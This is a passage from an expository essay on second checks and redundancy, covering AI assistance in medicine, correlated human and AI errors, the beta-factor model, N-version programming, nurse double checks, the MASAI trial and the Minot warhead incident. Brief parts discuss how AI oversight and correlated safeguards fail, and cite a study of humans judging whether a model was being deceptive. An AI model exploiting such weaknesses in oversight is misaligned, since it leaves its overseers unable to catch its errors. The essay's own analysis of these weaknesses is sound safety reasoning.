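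Neither result shows that people would do better without AI. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist classifies 70% of scans correctly alone, and performs as shown in the table when using AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the radiologist will be correct in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of cases. The AI helps overall, although it causes many errors when it is wrong. The benefit disappears if the AI's accuracy falls below about 83%, which could happen at a hospital with different equipment or patients.

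People can also trust a machine too little. In Kenya, clinicians often failed to act fully on AI Consult's alerts, most of which were sound. Lee and Seppelt call the match between trust and a machine's real abilities *calibration*. They report that trust tends to change slowly and may stay low after a machine becomes reliable again. It can even depend on a display's colours and layout.

Some people offset a safety benefit by taking more risk. Lee and Seppelt give the example of antilock brakes, which help drivers keep control in an emergency but have not produced the expected safety gains, partly because drivers changed their behaviour. The PARTS data on emergency braking are more encouraging. Rear-end crashes fell by about half, and that figure already includes the effect of any change in how drivers behaved in response to the technology.

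### Does AI reduce doctors' skill?

The most direct clinical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, then used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared the *adenoma detection rate* in examinations without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

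The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is consistent with doctors having come to rely on the AI and searching less well without it.

But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Patients or working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so doctors may have been busier. The detection rate *with* AI was 25.3%, also lower than before AI was introduced. Loss of skill could explain part of that drop, but so could a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas.

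Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability but become used to waiting for the machine to highlight something. If so, a reminder might correct the habit, whereas a lost skill would require retraining. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a longer period and then test them all without it.

The timing of the machine's help may matter too. AI that marks growths while a doctor is looking for them can replace part of the doctor's own search. AI Consult checks work the clinician has already done, and its users seemed to learn from it. Neither study tested whether timing affects skill.

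### Practising without the machine

The most obvious remedy for lost skill is practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Airlines often do the reverse. Flight Safety Foundation reported that an audience member at a presentation complained that the industry relies on pilots' manual skills in a malfunction but normally requires automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing.

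Practice should cover mental tasks as well as handling the controls. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. These results are only partly consistent with Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade as well.

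Returning a task to people for a while can also reduce complacency. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996) that people who briefly took over an automated task were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. But the period of manual control has to be safe. A hospital could schedule some examinations without AI, but if AI finds more cancers, those patients would be more likely to have a cancer missed.

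Simulators avoid that risk, but they cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. BEA also noted that trainees who know the scenario do not experience the surprise of a real failure.

### Showing effort, grading warnings and allowing time

A display that shows how hard a machine is working can help guard against decompensation. An autopilot's display, for example, might show what share of its available control the autopilot is using. Seppelt and Lee tested a similar idea in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007). In a driving simulator, they gave some drivers a continuous display comparing their distance and speed relative to the car ahead with the cruise control's limits. In traffic, these drivers were more likely to switch the system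 off before it reached those limits. When the system could not brake hard enough, they responded faster and had no collisions. This is good evidence for the principle, although the study tested only one kind of automation, in a simulator.

Warnings can also be graded, becoming stronger as danger grows. *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004) compared graded warnings with a single-stage alarm for distracted drivers in a simulator. Graded warnings gave drivers a larger safety margin and led to fewer inappropriate reactions to needless alerts. In a second experiment, drivers trusted graded warnings more than the single-stage alarm.

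But extra warnings may not help someone who is already overloaded. On Air France 447, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the long stall warning. The BEA thought this noise and the pilots' workload might have kept them from recognising the stall warning. A system with many alarms therefore needs to silence or postpone the less important ones.

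The evidence for gradual handover is more indirect. It shows that people need time to take over, but not how a machine should share control with them in the meantime. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A car that gave everyone the average time would hand over too early for the slower drivers.

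A gradual handover also requires the machine to detect in advance that it is reaching its limits and keep working until the person is ready. An autopilot could do this when an imbalance grows slowly, but might not if it had just lost its airspeed readings. Bainbridge argued that if a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and that if engineers cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

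## How much safety does a second check add?

A machine that makes people less careful may still be worth having, because a hazard gets through only if the machine and the person both miss it. If their failures are independent, the probability that both miss it is the product of their separate miss rates, *p*₁ × *p*₂.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this rule to defend imperfect AI. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers concluded that current models were unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. Suppose a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. Together they miss 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, so even an AI that is worse than the researcher can catch most of what the researcher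 overlooks.

The benefit is greater when the person is less reliable. A tired researcher who misses 50% of hazards on a night shift would miss only 15% with the AI's help.

These illustrative numbers depend on the assumptions that the researcher and the language model make unrelated errors, that the researcher acts on every alert, and that the researcher stays as careful as before. Radpour discusses these conditions but does not calculate what happens when they fail. He argues that the errors should be largely unrelated because a language model does not get tired or become used to a danger after months of routine. But some problems, such as a missing line in the experimental plan, can make a hazard hard for both to recognise.

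### When both miss the same hazards

If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the joint miss rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With *r* = 0.3, the researcher and the AI miss about 11.5% of hazards together, nearly twice the original 6%, so the AI prevents 8.5 misses per 100 hazards instead of 14. At these miss rates, *r* cannot exceed about 0.76, where the AI misses everything the researcher misses and adds no safety. Adding more safeguards would not help if they all failed together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that if ten AI safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail at once 10% of the time.

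*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far human and AI errors overlap on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and a language model on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, which would raise Radpour's 6% to 13.5%. The researchers chose tasks that models found difficult, so the correlation could differ in a laboratory.

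### When people ignore alerts or stop looking

An alert prevents nothing if the person dismisses it. If the researcher acts on a share *a* of the AI's correct alerts, the joint miss rate for independent errors is

*p*₁(1 − *a*(1 − *p*₂))

If the researcher acts on half of them, the pair misses 13% of hazards. This is realistic, since the Kenyan clinicians who used AI Consult often failed to act fully on sound advice.

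The researcher may also become complacent. Suppose the researcher misses 20% of hazards when working alone, and the AI misses 30%. If the researcher acts on every alert, the pair does better than the researcher alone until the researcher's own miss rate rises to about 67%, since 0.30 × 0.67 is about 0.20. If the researcher acts on only half of the alerts, the pair does worse once that miss rate passes about 31%.

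People can become this inattentive when they have other work to do, as the volunteers did in the complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

Complacency matters less when the AI misses fewer hazards. If the AI misses 10% of hazards and the person acts on every alert, the pair will miss at most 10%, even if the person stops looking for hazards.

Seeing the AI's answer can also make a person's errors more like the AI's. When Shi and colleagues showed people a model's three leading answers, overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions the model got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People therefore became much less useful as a check on the model, which their overall accuracy did not show. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing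 them advice, which would keep the advice from influencing that first judgement.

### Why extra copies soon stop helping

Engineers often cannot measure the correlation between components that rarely fail. Many use the *beta-factor model* instead. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables every copy at once. The share with a common cause is called β. If each of *n* copies fails with probability *p*, and one working copy is enough, the probability that the whole system fails is approximately

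((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ + β*p*

The first term shrinks rapidly as engineers add copies, but the second does not change. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start 1% of the time and β is 10%:

| Number of pumps | System failures per million demands, if independent | System failures per million demands, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

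The second pump prevents almost 90% of system failures. The third prevents only 7% of those that remain, and the fourth prevents almost none. Eliminating half of the common causes would prevent far more failures than adding the third and fourth pumps. Two pumps would then fail together about 580 times per million, a rate that no number of extra pumps could achieve while all the common causes remained.

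*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an earlier study with some data for β between 7% and 40%. That study considered a three-component system that needs at least two working components and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time with a realistic allowance for common causes.

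Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Better manufacturing might remove most of a pump's individual faults but leave a design mistake that all the pumps share. If it reduced each pump's failure rate in the example from 1% to 0.2% without affecting the common causes, β would rise from 10% to 50%. A pair of pumps would then fail only 7% less often, even though each pump failed 80% less often.

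The model also simplifies by assuming that a common cause always disables every copy. Some causes affect only a few, and then a third or fourth copy may help more than the model predicts.

To reduce β, engineers need to know what connects the failures. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the *root cause*, which explains why a component failed, from the *coupling factor*, which explains why several failed. At Talerddig, the root cause was a slippery rail, and the coupling factor was that every brake depended on the wheels' grip. Rausand advises looking for similarities between components, such as shared design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location.

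### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Running the same program on several computers gives no protection against a mistake in the code. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification to guard against such mistakes, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Its supporters generally assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

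*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

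Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had separately made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others considered only one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a straight line. Shared teachers are not an obvious explanation, because in the preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities.

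The experiment was limited to short programs, mostly inexperienced programmers and a single problem. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the method might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

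A recent replication supports them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Over a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Like the students, the agents tended to make the same mistakes as one another. The most common was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

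Neither experiment could have proved independence for the most critical software, even if it had found no excess of shared failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can do so at the extremely low failure rates such software requires. If two programs should fail together no more than once in a billion hours, observing one shared failure would take, on average, more than 100,000 years of testing.

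### Why do independent checkers make the same mistakes?

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the proportion of all possible programs that would fail on a given input. If two programs are picked at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

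(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 10% of programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and that none fail on the rest. A program then fails on 0.1% of inputs on average. Two programs would both fail on one input in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to equipment and people. Littlewood describes two pumps of the same type. If one fails, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the earlier example, low sun made both the driver and the camera more likely to fail.

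Variation in how difficult inputs are can greatly increase the number of checkers a system needs. Eckhardt and Lee consider hypothetical programs that each fail on an average of two in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. With the variation in difficulty they assume, achieving that rate would take 17 programs.

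Adding programs to a majority vote helps correct mistakes that few programs make, but it makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a single program has a 60% chance of failing on it, a majority vote among three has a 65% chance, and a vote among five has a 68% chance.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, offer a more hopeful extension. They consider teams that deliberately use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the proportions of programs that would fail under each method, the probability that both fail is

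(mean of θ₁)(mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is negative if each method tends to do well where the other does badly. The pair then does better than independent programs would. For example, a laboratory's hazards might be half chemical and half electrical. If a chemist misses 2% of the chemical hazards and 20% of the electrical ones, and an electrician does the reverse, each misses 11% overall. Two chemists working separately would both miss about 2% of hazards. A chemist and an electrician would both miss only 0.4%, which is less than the 1.2% given by multiplying their average miss rates.

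Littlewood thought a negative covariance was unlikely in practice, since some problems are hard for everyone. Two deliberately different checkers can still do better than two of the same kind, provided the new method is not much less reliable. But the differences have to affect which mistakes the checkers make. In the replication by Ron and colleagues, 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems had failures that could be compared. In 87 of them, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language did not remove the overlap either.

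A person may be less likely than a second AI to make the same errors as the first AI. Shi and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.60 between two models from different companies and 0.41 between people and a model. That advantage depends on the person judging the case separately. A nurse who reads a colleague's calculation before checking a dose may repeat the colleague's mistake.

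### Who should be able to stop the action?

So far, a single alert has been enough to prevent harm. This rule also lets either checker stop a safe action by mistake. Suppose that the researcher wrongly stops 5% of safe experiments and the AI would stop 10%. The laboratory could let either of them stop an experiment, or stop it only when both agree:

| Rule for stopping an experiment | Hazards missed if errors are independent | Hazards missed if *r* is 0.3 | Safe experiments stopped if errors are independent | Safe experiments stopped if *r* is 0.3 |
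|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher decides alone | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Either can stop it | 6% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Both must agree | 44% | 38.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

As with duplicate sensors, letting either checker stop the experiment reduces missed hazards but increases false stops. Requiring both to agree before stopping it does the opposite, and here it makes the pair miss about twice as many hazards as the researcher alone.

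Correlated errors affect the two rules differently. They make it more likely that both checkers are wrong and less likely that at least one is. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves this for positively associated errors in general. A customer of the functional-safety company exida was puzzled when raising β lowered the calculated probability of failure for a system that needed all four of its components to work. The probability fell because more of the failures were concentrated in shared events, so there were fewer occasions on which at least one component failed.

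Radpour treats false alarms as minor "operational friction" and leaves them out of the calculation. But when hazards are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the additional hazards caught. Suppose that one experiment in 100 is hazardous. In 10,000 experiments, letting either the AI or the researcher stop work, instead of only the researcher, would catch 14 more hazards if their errors were independent, but it would also stop about 940 more safe experiments. That is about 67 extra false stops for each additional hazard caught. This may be worthwhile if the hazard is an explosion and a false stop takes a minute to resolve. However, so many interruptions could lead researchers to dismiss alerts, which would raise the joint miss rate.

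The laboratory could compromise by adding another AI with the same error rates as the first and stopping an experiment when at least two of the three checkers detect a hazard. If all their errors are independent, the group misses 17.4% of hazards and stops 1.9% of safe experiments. Both rates are lower than the researcher's own, but the group still misses nearly three times as many hazards as two checkers would if either could stop the work.

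Correlated errors can undo this benefit. If the two AIs always make the same errors, they outvote the researcher in every disagreement. The group then performs like one AI working alone, missing 30% of hazards and stopping 10% of safe experiments, and the laboratory is less safe than it would be with only the researcher.

Voting among programs can help even when their failures are not fully independent. When Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs, a two-out-of-three vote failed 131 times per million inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 0.3 times per million. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so voting was a much smaller improvement over a typical program.

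Two checkers can be enough if the system can do something safe when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures.

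Many decisions have no such safe default, so somebody has to work out which checker is right. A doctor who receives two conflicting diagnoses, for example, may harm the patient by treating the wrong disease or by waiting. In a study by Shi and colleagues, the model alone was right on 65.3% of questions, and at least one of the model and the human panel was right on 78.0%. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have added almost 13 percentage points to the model's accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-model pairs. On average, even the best rule for each combination was 0.3 points less accurate than always using whichever of the two was better overall.

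## Do double checks by people catch more errors?

In many hospitals, nurses must have a colleague check the order, the dose and the patient before giving certain drugs. Researchers have struggled to show that this second check makes much difference. Hospitals have relied on it for decades, reasoning that it would stop most errors if the two nurses' mistakes were independent.

### Two nurses, one dose

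How the nurses divide the work matters. In an *independent* double check, each nurse works from the original order without telling the other what to expect. In a *primed* double check, the first nurse gives the second information that can influence the check, such as the drug's name.

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies, seven of which compared error rates with and without double checks. They rated only three of the 13 as good, and none measured harm to patients. Only about 1% to 4% of medication errors cause harm, so a study would need a huge number of doses to detect a difference in harm. A later hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful if staff had double-checked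 the drug. But the audit compared errors with one another, so it cannot show how many errors the checks prevented.

The largest randomised trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when two of them checked and 2.98 when one did, a reduction of 29%, or less than one error per 1,000 doses. Double-checking took an estimated 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses on one geriatric ward. At that rate, preventing one recorded error would take about 20 hours. The true time per error prevented may be much lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss most errors. Observers who watch nurses usually find errors in 20% to 25% of doses.

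In a second trial, of 5,238 insulin injections, double-checking seemed to reduce errors until the researchers allowed for differences between individual nurses. The trial was also biased towards double-checking, because nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors, while researchers looked for the other group's errors in patients' records.

The most detailed evidence comes from a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers shadowed 298 nurses in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for only 36 (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

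| Hospital policy | Errors per 100 doses with a double check | Errors per 100 doses without a complete double check | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double check. The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure, other than timing errors, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

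The required checks made no clear difference. Since almost all of them were primed, the study cannot show whether independent checks would have worked. But priming alone does not explain this result, because nurses also primed nearly all of the optional checks, which were associated with fewer errors. Nurses may have asked for an optional check when they were unsure, and those with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. The study does not establish that optional checks work better than required ones, because the researchers did not assign checks at random and the confidence intervals for the two kinds of check overlap widely.

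Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that time added up to about 133 hours a day and cost about A$2.7 million a year.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can count missed errors exactly in simulations, because they know where the errors are. In one simulation that Koyama and colleagues rated as good, researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give either a drug that required a double check or one that did not, and planted two errors. All the pairs in the double-check group noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. Only 33% of the double-check group noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others, and this difference was not statistically significant.

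The double-check group also gave a different drug, insulin, while the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. Nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy. Pairs who checked independently found both errors more often than pairs who primed each other. This supports independent checking, but the trial randomised nurses only to double or single checks, so more careful pairs may have chosen to check independently.

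The gap between drug errors and dose errors makes sense because a nurse can compare the name on a vial with the name on a chart at a glance, but checking a dose may require a fresh calculation. In an observational study of 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital, nurses followed the double-checking policy at least 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but only 30% of the time for dose calculation. In the simulation study *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. A chart may therefore have two signatures without both people having calculated the dose.

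### Two radiologists, one scan

Traditional breast screening also relies on a second person, with two radiologists reading each mammogram. The second reader may see a tumour that the first missed, but this doubles the reading work, and Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* notes that breast radiologists are in short supply.

Even two radiologists miss many cancers. In Sweden's MASAI trial, standard double reading detected 73.8% of cancers, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The rest were mostly *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. If two equally good radiologists missed cancers independently, each would have to miss about half for the pair to miss 26%. More likely, both tend to miss the same faint tumours, and some tumours may not have been visible at all. If either reader's suspicion were enough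 to detect a cancer, the second could have raised the detection rate by anything from almost nothing to about 25 percentage points. The trial does not narrow this range, because no group had a single radiologist working without AI.

The trial instead tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports the final results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

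*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening reduced the reading workload by 44%, which implies that roughly one scan in eight still had two readers. The main question was whether more cancers would be missed. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The AI-supported method was *non-inferior*, meaning the researchers could rule out that it was worse by more than a margin they had set in advance.

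The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although headlines reported a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it. With so few cases, the results are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 19% more. The evidence that radiologists found more cancers at screening with AI is stronger. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, and the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

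MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can drop most second readings if it gives the remaining readers AI support. It does not show that second readings were useless, because the trial removed them and added AI at the same time.

### Six warheads at Minot

A second check can also fail because nobody really does it. In August 2007, the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews were supposed to replace the nuclear warheads with dummy payloads first. A B-52 bomber was to carry 12 missiles, six on each of two mounts called pylons, but the missiles on one pylon still had their warheads.

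The official inquiry, by Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, traces the mistake to the schedule. Staff had substituted one pylon for another and prepared the substitute. But the slides they used at planning meetings still listed the original, and a supervisor copied its number from meeting notes onto a whiteboard. Several people could still have caught the error:

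1. The handling team was supposed to shine a torch through a small window in each missile and read the label on the payload. One sergeant testified to having asked a colleague whether the pylon was "good to go" and having been told that it was. Other witnesses disputed parts of this account, but the team did not do the check properly.
2. The tow driver was supposed to verify the payload before connecting the trailer, and did not.
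3. The munitions control centre was supposed to look up the pylon in a database, which would have shown the warheads. The controller authorised the move without looking, and testified to never having been trained to do so.
4. The bomber's radar navigator was supposed to check all 12 missiles, but checked only one, on the pylon with dummy payloads. Looking at one missile on each pylon would have revealed the mistake.

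The prepared pylon also carried paper signs that marked it as safe to ferry. The other pylon had no signs, and nobody acted on that. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) lists another check, by the aircraft's crew chief, but Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, write that technical orders did not require the crew chief to check missiles that everyone expected to be non-nuclear.

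One colleague did notice the error. While the handling team was still at the storage shelters, the head of the shop that prepared the missiles told one of the team's supervisors that the pylon had not been through her shop. The supervisor promised to get back to her, then telephoned the team, checked another schedule and looked at the whiteboard. All three sources supported the move, so he let it go ahead. But they all had the same faulty information, while she knew what work her shop had done. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if the supervisor had called her back.

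The warheads spent the night on the bomber at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew about 1,400 miles to Barksdale. A crew there followed its checklist, looked through the windows and found them. By then the warheads had been gone for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing, according to the chairman's statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). Raaberg told the committee that about 25 people had failed to carry out a duty, and his report describes the failure of the supervisors who ran the schedule as "too much trust and no verification".

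The Defense Science Board found that the checks had been weakening for years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had begun connecting the trailer before it was finished. On the day of the incident, the pylon left its shelter 22 minutes after the doors opened. The Air Force had also dropped a rule that staff sign for each bomber weapon by serial number whenever it changed hands. Some staff did not think that "verify" meant physically looking. Inspectors had failed to notice these changes.

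### Why shared checks get weaker

When two people share a check, each may do less because the other is there. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Suppose a nurse working alone misses 10% of errors. If each nurse misses 32% when working with a partner, the pair will still miss about 10%, even if their misses are independent. Seniority can make this worse. In the simulation with planted errors, some second nurses falsely reassured a colleague who had raised a concern, or rushed them.

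A checker who knows the expected answer may also look for signs that it is right and overlook signs that it is wrong (*confirmation bias*). Koyama and colleagues report that, according to psychological theory, any priming can substantially reduce the chance of detecting an error. Even an independent checker usually knows whose work it is and may trust an experienced colleague too much. At Minot, everyone had heard that the missiles carried dummy payloads, so each check seemed a formality.

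Checks also compete with other work. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available among the main barriers. In Sydney, nurses were more likely to complete required checks at weekends, perhaps because wards were quieter.

Finally, people may stop looking carefully for something they almost never find. Radiologists in the German screening study found cancer in only about six of every 1,000 women. The error at Minot was even rarer. Newton said in the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007) that nothing like the incident had ever happened before. Rarity cannot explain the Sydney results, because errors there were common. But many departures from policy may have been normal practice on the ward, in which case a second nurse would not have seen them as errors.

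These explanations are plausible, but they rest mostly on interviews, accident reports and general psychology. The hospital trials tested whether double-checking worked but did not test why it failed.

### When is a second human check worth having?

MASAI provides the best trial evidence for using second checks selectively. In that trial, the second radiologist was kept for the scans most likely to show cancer, although AI chose those scans and helped to read them. For medicines, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep independent double checks but use them judiciously. The Sydney results for optional checks fit this advice, but they are observational.

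*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, offers some evidence that double checks reduce errors. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check did not have significantly higher odds than those that checked every drug, which would be surprising if the checks explained the difference. Units that already had more errors, or reported them more openly, may have chosen to double-check only high-risk drugs.

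The case for independent checks rests on the simulation and on theory. To make a check independent, a hospital could ask the second nurse to calculate the dose from the original order and write it down before seeing the first nurse's answer. No trial in a working hospital has shown that this prevents more errors than a primed check, and the Sydney nurses hardly ever checked independently, even though their hospital had a detailed policy. A hospital that wants independent checks may need to require fewer checks, so that nurses have time to do them properly.

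The case for two further features rests only on reasoning from the Minot incident. The second person should consult different evidence, as the head of the preparation shop did, and should be able to stop the work until someone resolves the disagreement. The Defense Science Board also recommended restoring signatures and serial numbers at each handover. This would show who was responsible, but people can also fall into signing without checking unless they have to record something they can learn only by looking.

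A machine may sometimes be a better second checker. In a study of 12 rural American hospitals that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, 9 of 10 errors reached patients with double checks, 16 of 23 with single checks, and 4 of 12 with bar-code scanning. The reviewers rated the study as poor, and the numbers are too small to rank the methods. But a scanner compares codes the same way every time, and a colleague's seniority does not affect the result. Scanning can confirm that a nurse has picked up the drug on the order, but not that the doctor ordered the right one.

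## Do overlapping organisations make hazardous technology safer?

Two nurses who check the same dose usually work on the same ward, under the same manager and from the same chart. Separate organisations can differ much more. Each has its own staff and records, and one may have the power to make the other stop. But overlap between them is expensive, and governments have often treated it as waste.

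The political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with a flight that developed a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau attributed airliners' reliability and adaptability to their redundancy.

Landau thought the same could be true of government, partly because officials often do not know as much as they think. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he writes that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. For example, if only one office estimates the risk of floods and its estimate is wrong, nobody in government may notice until a flood comes. A second office's estimate might also be wrong, but if the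 two differ, somebody has a reason to investigate.

The argument for overlapping organisations does not require them to be fully independent. Two offices that share many assumptions will miss many of the same errors, but they can still catch some of each other's mistakes.

### Many eyes on a flight deck

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Such organisations became known as *high-reliability organisations*.

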